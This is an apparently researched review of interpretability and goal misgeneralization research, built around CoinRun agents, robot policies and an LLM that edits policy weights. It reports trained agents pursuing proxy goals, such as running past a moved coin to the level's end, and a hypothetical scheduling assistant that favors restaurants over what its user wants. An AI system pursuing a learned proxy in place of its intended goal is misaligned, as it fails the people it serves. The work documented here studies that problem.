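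Ahmed and colleagues also held individual features at a high value to check whether they were named correctly. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. The feature for moving in the +x direction predicted that movement well, but holding it high reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent. The researchers intervened only to verify features, and they say their method "does not offer a way to recover from failure".

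In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose activity changes at key moments, such as a grasp, and set them to zero one at a time to see how the robot's behavior changed. This is similar to the CoinRun edit but leaves the weights unchanged. In OpenVLA, the success rate fell from 68.0 to 48.8 percent on average, while zeroing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, zeroing a single high-ranking feature often reduced success from 96.4 percent to almost zero. In the part that processes images and language, doing so lowered success by less than 3 percentage points, which may be another case of redundancy.

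These edits were also less selective than the buzzsaw edit. Features chosen for one task mattered about as much for other tasks, so zeroing them removed something more general than the ability to handle a particular event.

Jin and colleagues came closest to a constructive result when they amplified features instead of removing them. On two bowl-placing tasks, multiplying a feature by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimeters higher, and it succeeded in all 50 trials. But lifting the bowl higher wasn't a goal of the task, so this shows control over the movement, not a correction. One of the two features came from the random comparison group, so the result is little evidence that the ranking finds useful features. The researchers write that choosing a feature and a strength to get a desired change remains an open problem.

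*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes finer control. Its method groups related directions into a single feature, which can then represent something like a position in space. When the robot was instructed to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table, editing a few features redirected its predicted reach to the other. The researchers also used a feature for recovering from failures to find the training data behind that behavior. That data made up less than 1.4 percent of what was used to fine-tune (further train) the model. Hiding it during fine-tuning removed the robot's useful ability to recover from failures.

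None of these studies reports that editing a sparse feature made an agent succeed more often. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) say the same about two earlier studies that used sparse autoencoders on robot policies, and they chose a different kind of direction for their own attempt.

### Edits that raised success

For each task, Lei and colleagues collected up to ten successful and ten failed attempts and trained a simple classifier to distinguish π0.5's activations in the successes from those in the failures. They then used the classifier's weights as a direction to add to the model's activations, without looking for features with recognizable meanings. On 15 tasks with unfamiliar layouts or scenes, the average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 percent.

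This improves behavior, but with little explanation of why. Each task needed its own direction and strength. The researchers tried several values to choose the strength, and experimented to find out whether to add or subtract the direction. On some tasks, pushing the activations toward what the classifier labeled as failure may help. The researchers suggest that the direction represents some factor that a task can have too much or too little of, but they don't say what the factor is.

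Activation edits have other drawbacks. According to *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering at a fixed strength often stops the robot from grasping the first object, and adjusting the strength continuously works better. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an edit that made a navigation robot reason before acting raised its success rate from 37.2 to 74.4 percent, but a human operator had to switch the edit on after noticing that the robot had taken a wrong turn or was going in circles.

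The clearest answers to the question about editing came in November 2026, when a language model edited a network's weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a car-driving policy that never got the car over a red strip. After Astra's edit, the car backed up and jumped over the strip to its target. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes the repaired network as a reinforcement learning policy, so it is more similar to the CoinRun agent than the robot models are. According to *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (2026), Astra changed 3.5 percent of the network's 171,664 weights, or about 6,000. The buzzsaw edit needed only about 800, but deleting a signal is a much simpler change than producing a new maneuver.

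A successful edit doesn't prove that the editor understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find an improvement by searching, without understanding the network.

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, ran a more thorough test on π0.5. The policy could turn on a stove when asked in familiar words, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate. Astra could inspect the weights and run a limited number of practice trials, but it couldn't train the policy. It traced the problem to the embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In its best attempt, Astra changed 65 of the 257,152 rows, moving each toward the rows of familiar words such as "stove", "bowl" and "wine":

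new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × familiar row

where α was between 0.5 and 1. With α = 1 the familiar word replaces the unfamiliar one completely. Where a word was ambiguous, Astra used the average of several familiar rows.

On 765 rephrased instructions that Astra hadn't seen, the edit raised success from 86.3 to 92.0 percent, repairing 48 failures and causing 4 new ones. Moving the same rows equally far in random directions gave a success rate of 85.2 percent, so the direction of the change mattered. Replacing every chosen row completely gave 90.5 percent. Most of the benefit came from working out which words the policy handled incorrectly and what they should mean. Carefully blending the rows instead of replacing them added little or nothing.

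This edit meets the standard for a correction much better than any of the sparse-feature edits, apart from the four new failures. It was also easier to contain, because the policy uses a row of the embedding table only when that row's word appears in the instruction. For the 430 test instructions without any of the edited words, the policy computes exactly what it did before, and none of the outcomes changed. The CoinRun network processes every frame through the edited layer, so only testing could show whether the buzzsaw edit had side effects. Astra also didn't have to discover what the rows represent, since each one belongs to a known piece of text, while the channels of a CoinRun agent have no such labels.

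The same method did poorly on other faults. In 13 further sessions with other tests and another robot policy, Astra rejected its final edit 12 times, and the one edit it kept brought no significant improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the successful edit gave the policy better access to a skill it already had. A robot that has dropped an object may need a skill the policy never learned, and changing how the policy processes a word won't add that skill.

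## How the number of training levels affects readable features

A network must contain features that people can recognize before anyone can edit them. The OpenAI researchers found such features in an agent trained on a new random level in every game. When they trained other agents on only a few hundred levels, they could not make sense of most of the features. The attribution results therefore already depended on varied training levels.

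### More levels, better play on new ones

In the original CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues measured how the number of training levels affects play. At the time, researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same levels, which can't distinguish a skilled agent from one that has memorized the levels. Cobbe and colleagues instead drew separate training and test levels from the same generator. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

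Every agent trained for 256 million steps, but the number of levels varied. Cobbe and colleagues give the average game length as 100 steps, so an agent with 100 levels plays each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 160 times.

They ran the experiment with a simple three-layer network and with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
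|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on few levels, both networks did almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The simple network did worse on its training levels as their number grew, presumably because it could no longer memorize them all. The deeper network kept succeeding on its training levels and needed far fewer of them than the simple network to do well on new ones.

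Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between training levels and new ones. Let n be the number of training levels, and let I measure how much the actor's features reveal about which of those levels the agent is playing. Then

average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

where D is twice the largest possible return. If the coin is worth 1, D is 2. I is largest when the features identify the level with certainty, in which case it equals ln n. The gap can then be at most 0.61 with 100 training levels, 0.09 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 100,000. An agent can therefore recognize every one of its training levels and still do well on new ones, provided it trained on enough of them. "All levels" here means all levels from the same generator.

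The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues also tested, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2 percent of them but only 87.5 percent of new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

### Scoring the features

To test whether the number of training levels also affects how readable an agent's features are, the OpenAI researchers first examined an agent trained on 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps remained in each level. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

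They then trained two agents at each of seven level counts, from 100 to 100,000, and used their interface to produce eight features for each agent. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, independently scored the features on how consistently they focused on the same objects and whether their attributions made sense. This gave four scores for each level count.

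| Training levels | New levels completed by the two agents (%) | Features judged readable, average (%) | Lowest and highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 and 64 | 20 | 4 to 53 |
| 300 | 67 and 68 | 13 | 6 to 23 |
| 1,000 | 75 and 73 | 14 | 10 to 21 |
| 3,000 | 90 and 90 | 35 | 24 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 98 and 97 | 68 | 54 to 90 |
| 30,000 | 99 and 99 | 85 | 75 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 99 and 99 | 84 | 70 to 96 |

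All 14 agents completed more than 99 percent of their training levels, so training success gave no hint of these differences.

The two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53 percent of the features readable and the other judged 9 percent. But the overall trend is larger than the disagreements. Each researcher judged at most 53 percent of the features readable in every agent trained on 1,000 levels or fewer, and at least 70 percent in every agent trained on 30,000 or more.

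Success on new levels improved earlier than readability, though. Going from 100 to 1,000 training levels raised success on new levels by about 11 percentage points but made the features no more readable. With 3,000 levels, agents completed 90 percent of new levels, but the judges could make sense of only about a third of their features. Most of the gain in readability came between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, where success on new levels rose by only another 9 points.

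### How much the scores can show

The researchers listed several flaws in this experiment and called the results "primarily illustrative". The judges were not completely blind, since they could tell from a smooth graph of the value estimate that an agent had trained on few levels. The scoring was subjective and noisy. It was also tedious, so the researchers stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which biases the results toward showing a trend.

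Another problem is that the scoring criteria build in some connection between readability and generalization. A feature lost marks if its attribution made no sense, for instance if background objects affected the value estimate. Suppose an agent has memorized that a certain background appears near the end of level 37. A person could understand this feature once someone explained it, but it would still score badly. The scores therefore partly measure whether a feature is useful on other levels.

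The choice of features may also have made the effect look stronger. The interface selects features by their contribution to the value estimate. That estimate depends more on the particular level than the choice of action does, so memorizing levels is especially useful for predicting value. Features selected for their effect on the policy might have stayed readable with fewer training levels, but the researchers didn't report scores for them.

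### The diversity hypothesis

The scoring experiment tested the diversity hypothesis, which the researchers had formed while analyzing the main agent. According to this hypothesis, a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data varies enough at that level.

The "only if" half assumes that people can recognize a feature only if it is fairly general. A buzzsaw detector is useful on any level that contains a buzzsaw. With only 100 training levels, the network can do just as well by memorizing details of each one, so training doesn't favor a general detector.

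The "if" half is weaker, and the researchers don't expect it to hold strictly, because varying something irrelevant to the task won't produce a feature for it. They still expect it to hold often in practice because they think a lack of diversity is usually what prevents networks from learning general features.

A feature's "level of abstraction" is the kind of thing it represents, from patches of color to objects to the rules of the game. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects, and the researchers found readable features for objects. The game's visual patterns and rules vary little, and the earlier and later layers were much harder to read. The hypothesis fits these observations, but they are not an independent test of it because the researchers made them before proposing it.

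The researchers' attempt to increase visual variety fits the hypothesis less well. Retraining the agent with random sprites should have made its visual features more readable, but the generated pictures of those features didn't improve. The researchers suggested that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires, and CoinRun requires little visual skill even when the sprites vary. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can explain any failure by saying that the added variety didn't matter to the task. The researchers considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

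A better test would separate the effects of diversity and generalization. Cobbe and colleagues kept the number of training levels at 500 and improved success on new levels by penalizing large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout), and adding randomness to the agent's actions. If readable features come from generalization, these agents should have more of them than ordinary agents trained on the same 500 levels. If the features come directly from varied levels, both groups should have similar numbers. The OpenAI researchers listed the relationship between diversity, generalization and readable features as an open question.

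### What success on new levels leaves out

The agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99.3 percent of new levels, and the judges could make sense of most of their features. Neither result shows whether these agents were trying to reach the coin.

The coin was also at the far right in every test level, so testing on 10 million levels instead of 10,000 would make the score more precise but wouldn't show whether an agent seeks the coin or the end of the level. Finding that out requires placing the coin elsewhere, as jbkjr and Langosco did.

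The readable features have the same limitation. Layouts varied, so the network had to recognize buzzsaws in many surroundings. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so training never required the network to distinguish the two. A feature that responds to "coin" and one that responds to "coin near the end wall" would look the same in every sampled frame, and a judge would call either readable.

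### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the CoinRun experiment with stricter blinding or more judges, or tested the hypothesis directly in another game. Studies of other networks have produced mixed evidence on parts of the hypothesis.

An experiment on simulated robots that predates the hypothesis points to a complication. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared agents trained with and without random changes to what they saw. The varied training made the agents' internal representations more robust but also more entangled, meaning that they mixed different kinds of information together. Entangled representations are usually harder to read, so visual variety in this experiment seems to have helped the agents more than it helped people interpret them.

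The largest test with human judges, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used image classifiers and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to read than those trained on about 1 million. More accurate networks weren't easier to read either, although classification accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent.

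This counts against the idea that more data or better generalization makes networks more readable. It is weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis, which requires only that the data be diverse enough. A million varied photographs may already be past that point, just as CoinRun features became no more readable between 30,000 and 100,000 levels. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't test a network trained on a very narrow set of images, where the hypothesis predicts the largest effect.

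*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how well interpretability methods could detect unusual behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into language models. The results depended strongly on how the behavior had been trained in, even among models that showed it equally often. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the behavior substantially harder to detect in two cases and easier in two, and made little difference in four. Unrelated variety thus had no consistent effect, which agrees with the view that diversity has to be relevant to the task.

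In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) provide the closest parallel to the idea of levels of abstraction, although they measured generalization, not readability. They trained small language models on artificial sequences, each made by inserting one of 100 "facts" (pairs of symbols) into one of ten templates. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, then tested each fact in templates where it hadn't appeared.

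The problems depended on how the templates differed. Models trained with little variety had trouble learning where a fact belonged in a new template if the templates put facts in different positions. When all templates used the same positions, models learned this about equally fast at every level of variety. Models trained with little variety also got the background text wrong in new combinations, but only if its statistics differed between templates.

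Behnia and colleagues also tried to repair the models trained on data with little variety by retraining only the output layer on more varied data. This did not restore the models' ability to generalize, because the features feeding into that layer were already poor. Yet these models eventually reached perfect accuracy on the combinations of facts and templates they had trained on.

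## Moving the coin, and training on levels where it moves

The simplest way to find out whether an agent is pursuing the coin is to move the coin and watch the agent. Koch and colleagues described this experiment in a 2021 preprint, and Langosco and colleagues, largely the same team, published an extended version at a machine learning conference in 2022. They also trained new agents on levels where the coin sometimes moved, and these agents mostly learned to pursue it.

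### A prediction about proxy goals

The OpenAI researchers had found their agent's faults by examining its failures and the network behind them. Koch and colleagues started from a general argument about trained agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had made in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained system might solve its task by searching for actions that serve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one it was trained on. Koch and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent searches, but kept the prediction that it could carry its skills into a new environment and use them for something nobody intended. As far as they knew, no experiment had yet shown this.

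When a proxy goal exists, the agent may learn either the proxy or the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the proxy when that is easier, for example because the proxy depends on simpler features or brings reward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, although most people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

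CoinRun fits this description well, because an agent can go right without recognizing the coin. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, suggests that "go to the end of the level" also takes fewer of the network's parameters to encode than a goal that includes the coin. More settings of the weights would then produce it, so training would be more likely to reach one. A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. Agents that played without seeing anything still succeeded, which gives this some support because it suggests that an agent can earn reward by running right before it has learned to recognize anything. Nobody in the discussion had tested either idea.

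### Running past the coin

The team trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. Both the layouts and the coin's position changed, but new layouts alone cause few problems for agents trained on so many levels, so the coin's position is the likely cause of any large change in behavior.

The agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, a result the team found consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds. Reaching the end wall doesn't finish the level if the coin is somewhere else. In Shah and colleagues' videos of their own version of the experiment, the agent reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, earning no reward.

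An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained by the same recipe got the moved coin on 59.13 percent of levels. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it on 55.50 percent. The trained agent also dodges hazards, which the program can't do, so the small difference between them may have nothing to do with the coin.

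The agent could also behave this way if it had a goal other than "go right", such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the character can walk through. The agent tended to continue past the wall, which favors "go right".

### The formal definition

A low score on the new levels isn't enough to show goal misgeneralization, because an agent that jumps around at random also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore require that the agent's behavior on the new levels be goal-directed. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the game. One explanation treats the player as an agent pursuing some goal R. The other treats it as a device d, a policy that nobody optimized for anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

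agent mixture: p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

device mixture: p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight given in advance to each goal or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward on the new levels and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. That is, the agent does badly, but assuming it has some goal predicts its behavior better than assuming it has none.

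As a toy example, suppose the player walks six squares, around a corner, to a particular spot. If it were heading for that spot with occasional slips, each step might have a probability of 0.9, so the whole walk would have a probability of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If the spot is one of ten equally likely goals, and the other nine make this walk very unlikely, the agent mixture is about 0.053. If the only device considered picks one of four directions at random, the device mixture is 0.25⁶, or about 0.0002. The agent mixture is roughly 200 times larger, so the walk counts as goal-directed.

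Koch and colleagues tried the definition out on artificial walks across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They generated four kinds:

- The goal is in its usual place, and the player takes the shortest path to it.
- The goal has moved, but the player takes the shortest path to the usual place, like the coin-ignoring agent.
- The player knows only one fixed path and wanders at random for 50 steps unless it comes across that path.
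- The goal has moved, and the player takes the shortest path to the new place.

Only the second kind is meant to count as goal misgeneralization. The third imitates a capability failure. For devices, Langosco and colleagues used simple tables that choose a direction based only on the type of square ahead. They say the experiment validates the definition.

They made these calculations for the grid, but for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent. A calculation for CoinRun would depend heavily on which devices one considers. The rule "run right, and jump if something is in the way" is hardly a goal, but it predicts much of what the agent does. Giving that rule a high weight in advance would make the agent look less goal-directed, even though the agent would miss just as many coins.

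Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal on the new levels. They provisionally define it as capable if a little more training would make it achieve that goal well. The CoinRun agent plausibly meets this requirement, since getting a coin halfway through the level takes the same running and jumping as getting one at the end. This is less clear if the agent could reach the coin only by turning around, which it never had to do in training.

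### Placing some of the training coins at random

To see how stable the failure was, the team trained new agents, each with randomly placed coins in a different share of its training levels. The preprint compared shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, and the published version went up to 20 percent. The team tested each agent on levels that all had randomly placed coins, and counted how often it missed the coin and reached the end.

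Misgeneralization dropped sharply once just 2 percent of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and more randomization reduced it further. One reader of the preprint estimated from its graph that 2 percent cut the rate to about a third.

In the team's other experiments, the agents never encountered the test conditions during training. Here, all agents except those with a share of 0 percent had trained on some levels of the kind used in the test. The result therefore shows how little training on such levels is enough, but not whether an agent can learn to pursue the coin in places where it has never seen one.

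The published graph also includes a baseline for accidental hits. Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would run into an invisible coin, to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would get it anyway. Even the agents trained only on ordinary levels missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. They may have been slightly attracted to it, or an unexpected coin on the screen may have changed their behavior in some other way, for example by making them jump at a different moment.

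### Whether the new agents died more often

The reader who estimated the effect of the 2 percent share also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of levels with randomly placed coins grew. They suggested that a few such levels might be enough to make an agent attempt something harder than running right, but not enough to teach it to do that well.

The increase could also come partly from how the team counted failures. An agent that goes for the coin but falls into the lava on the way counts as a capability failure, although it has a better goal than one that runs past the coin. Some of the drop in goal failures may therefore come from failures shifting into the capability category.

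In the published version, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal failures on the levels with moved coins. The capability measurements show whether randomizing coins harms an agent's ordinary play, which is part of the standard for a correction. Neither measurement shows whether agents trained with randomized coins die more often when the coin has moved. That would require reporting how often each agent got the coin, died, or reached the end wall without the coin on those levels.

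Average reward avoids the problem of categories because an agent that misses the coin scores nothing, whatever the reason. Shah and colleagues used this measure when they repeated the experiment.

### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues trained their agents with V-MPO instead of PPO and gave them a recurrent network, which provided memory. They also used almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. When the coin was at the end of every level, the agents still learned to run to the end. This makes it unlikely that the original failure was due to PPO, a lack of memory or too few layouts.

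They also made the coin invisible during the test to check whether these agents reacted to it at all. The agents earned almost exactly the same reward as before, which suggests that they had collected moved coins only by accident.

Shah and colleagues changed how far from the end of the level the coin could be, rather than how many levels had a moved coin. They set its horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10 percentage points, and let it fall from there onto something solid. They trained agents with different ranges of positions and tested them on different ranges, using ten training runs per setting and 1,000 games per trained agent.

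Agents that trained with the coin in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect it anywhere. The positions came in steps of 10 percent, so these agents had only seen the coin 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way across. In the videos, an agent trained this way still dodges obstacles and monsters, though the main examples are cherry-picked.

This result complements the one from Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in few levels but let it appear anywhere in them. Shah and colleagues moved the coin in about two-thirds of the levels but never far from the end, so their agents had to apply what they had learned to coin positions they had never seen.

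Moving the coin from 80 percent to, say, 40 percent of the way along the level may be a smaller change than it sounds. The frame is centered on the character, so the agent sees its surroundings but not how far along the level it is. Unless the end wall is in view, a coin on a platform ahead looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end. The agent also starts at the far left either way, so it normally approaches the coin from the left.

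### Why so little variation can be enough

It seems surprising at first that moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels could change what an agent pursues, because learning to pursue the coin raises average reward so little. If an agent that runs right gets the moved coin by accident about 55 percent of the time, learning to pursue it can add at most 4.5 points, out of 10, on a level with a moved coin, or 0.09 points averaged over all levels.

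But the reward on the other 98 percent of the levels doesn't favor either goal, so those levels hardly counteract the ones with moved coins, which all favor the coin. When every coin was at the end, something other than reward must have determined which goal the agent learned, such as how easy each one is to learn. Even a small difference in reward may be enough to overcome that.

The levels with moved coins also take up more than 2 percent of the training steps, because an agent that misses the coin and reaches the end has to wait there until the time limit. For a rough estimate, suppose that two of 100 levels have a moved coin, and that the agent gets the coin in 100 steps on every level except one of those two, where it misses the coin and takes 1,000 steps. The two levels then account for 1,100 of 10,900 steps, or about 10 percent.

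Accidental hits on the moved coin also help the agent learn. When the agent runs into a coin halfway through a level, the reward arrives earlier than the critic estimated, and PPO makes the actions that led there more likely. PPO makes actions less likely if they take the agent past the coin, because the expected reward never comes. Both outcomes are common, so the agent can learn from the difference between them from early on. If accidental hits were very rare, it would have far fewer successes to learn from.

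This explanation fits the results, but neither team tested it directly. A little variation isn't always enough, since the agent in the maze game kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

### Whether getting the coin is intended

A higher success rate shows that the new agent gets the coin more often, but not whether it acts in order to get the coin. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, they say an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have no reason to prefer that action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

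They illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

For trained networks, whose beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues use a test of intention that depends only on behavior. The experimenter fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. The set of fixed outcomes must also be as small as possible, so that side effects such as the destroyed car don't count. They prove that this test gives the same answer as a definition based on the agent's beliefs and preferences, provided the agent always acts optimally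 whatever the experimenter changes and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to the published CoinRun results. When the coin is directly in front of the ordinary agent, the agent still continues to the end of the level, so by their test it didn't intend to get the coin. On ordinary levels, getting the coin is like Alice's car, something that happens on the way to something else. The agent trained with varied coin positions no longer travels to the end when the coin is right in front of it, so by their test it intended to get the coin.

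They note that a complete test would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which isn't feasible. So the result for the ordinary agent shows only that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own for running to the end. They also note that, under the definition, any system that adapts its behavior may count as having intentions, and that the definition works better for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

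Another difficulty is that a CoinRun level ends when the agent takes the coin. If the coin is in its path, even an agent that only runs right will take it and never reach the end. The definition also requires that the agent get the coin, and moving the coin doesn't guarantee that. A cleaner test would give the agent the coin at the start, remove it from the level and let the game continue. An agent whose only goal was the coin would then have no reason to run to the end. But no CoinRun agent has trained under such rules, so an agent might keep running right from habit, and the result would be hard to interpret.

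The existing evidence supports only the conclusion that "get the coin" predicts the new agent's behavior much better than "go right" does. Unlike the old agent, the new one goes to the coin when the coin is in an unfamiliar place.

### Knowing what to vary

Training on varied coin positions works well for teaching agents to get moved coins. But both teams trained new agents, so these experiments don't show whether an agent that already ignores the coin would learn to pursue it with some further training on levels where the coin moves. Its strong habit of running right could slow the change, but it can already jump and dodge, so it might need less training than an untrained agent.

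New agents can also differ from each other by chance. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of another of the team's maze tasks. Changing only the random seed could change which goal an agent preferred, and a few agents behaved very differently from the rest. Comparing one old agent with one new agent would therefore not be a fair test. Shah and colleagues averaged over ten training runs per setting, which largely solves this problem, although an average can hide a single failed run.

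A more basic limit is that both teams knew which variable to randomize, because they had designed the test around the coin's position. Varying the position separates the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of moving right, but it doesn't separate goals that differ in some other way. In the original version of that maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places but always had the same color and shape. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

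Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Again, the researchers knew that the shorter games had left out periods without monsters. Training on games of 100 steps, which included such periods, fixed the problem.

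They think a core difficulty with this remedy is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deploying a system. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learns, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables whenever its user wants to see friends. Its designers would have had to include a pandemic in the training data to discover that it had learned to prefer restaurants over whatever the user wanted.

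## Attribution applied to the agent that ignores the coin

The attribution maps of the published CoinRun agent had marked the coin as positive, yet the agent ran past coins that had been moved. Koch, Langosco and colleagues, whose 2021 post appeared under the usernames jbkjr and Langosco, tried to find the cause of this mismatch. The critic might assign value to the coin wherever it was while the policy ignored it, or both might ignore a coin that was out of place.

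### What the tools showed on the new levels

The team used the OpenAI researchers' published tools to compute value function attributions for frames with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. This suggested that the critic, too, assigned value to the coin only in its usual place.

They also repeated the feature search on frames from levels with randomly placed coins. On ordinary levels, the search had produced one feature that clearly responded to coins. On the new levels, coins appeared among the top examples for several features, along with buzzsaws in some and colored ground in others. None seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The team called the results "somewhat inconclusive", since the network was sensitive to coins in some way but they couldn't tell how.

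They got a clearer answer from a simpler method, plotting the value estimate over one whole run on a level with a moved coin. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. They concluded that both the critic and the policy had come to favor the end of the level over the coin.

One run is weak evidence, and a reader asked whether there were others. The same reader doubted that the new feature search could be evidence against the original coin feature, because the two searches used different levels.

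### Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, who led the OpenAI study, accepted the team's conclusion about the agent's behavior but found several problems with their analysis of its features.

The moved-coin frames came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity squares. Their absence could affect the coin feature directly, because that feature also responds to one of them. The OpenAI researchers had published network weights and interfaces for both versions, so Hilton suggested repeating the analysis to see how much the version mattered.

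Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the new levels both to select the feature directions and to compute their attributions. The tools select the directions that contribute most to the value estimate in the frames they are given. If the coin contributes less on the new levels, the coin direction may drop out of the selection even though it still has some positive attribution. To check this, one could keep the directions found on ordinary levels and use the new levels only to compute attributions.

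If the coin direction does have a lower attribution on the new levels, the cause could be a smaller activation or a smaller average gradient, because attribution is the product of the two. Suppose the coin activation is normally 2 and the average gradient is 0.015, which gives an attribution of 0.03. If the attribution falls to 0.01 on the new levels, the activation could have dropped to about 0.67 with the gradient unchanged, or the gradient could have dropped to 0.005 with the activation unchanged.

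- The activation may have fallen to 0.67 while the gradient stayed at 0.015. The early layers then respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place.
- The activation may still be 2 while the gradient has fallen to 0.005. The early layers then detect the coin as well as before, but it has less effect on the value estimate.

Hilton expected a mixture of the two. The difference would matter for repairing the agent, because one case would require a better coin detector and the other a change in how the later layers use the detector's output.

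Hilton also pointed out that the example images show only a feature's strongest responses, so they can exaggerate the importance of an object that contributes little. Suppose a feature responds with a strength of 1.0 to ground of a certain color and 0.2 to a coin. Frames containing both reach 1.2 and rank highest, so every example contains a coin, although the coin supplies only a sixth of the response. The features that seemed to mix coins with colored ground may have been responding mainly to the ground.

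The team did not answer these points in the comments. The points don't cast doubt on the published agent's behavior, but they mean that the feature analysis can't establish how the agent's critic responds to a moved coin.

### Testing the critic without features

For the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tested the critic in ways that didn't require identifying any features. They used their own agents, which had trained on the Procgen version of CoinRun, so the difference between versions of the game no longer mattered.

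The critic's value estimates for 950 images, taken from different stages of levels with and without a visible coin, were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, including the end, where it had been throughout training. The critic therefore seems to have made little use of the coin even in its usual place, rather than only failing to recognize it in unfamiliar ones.

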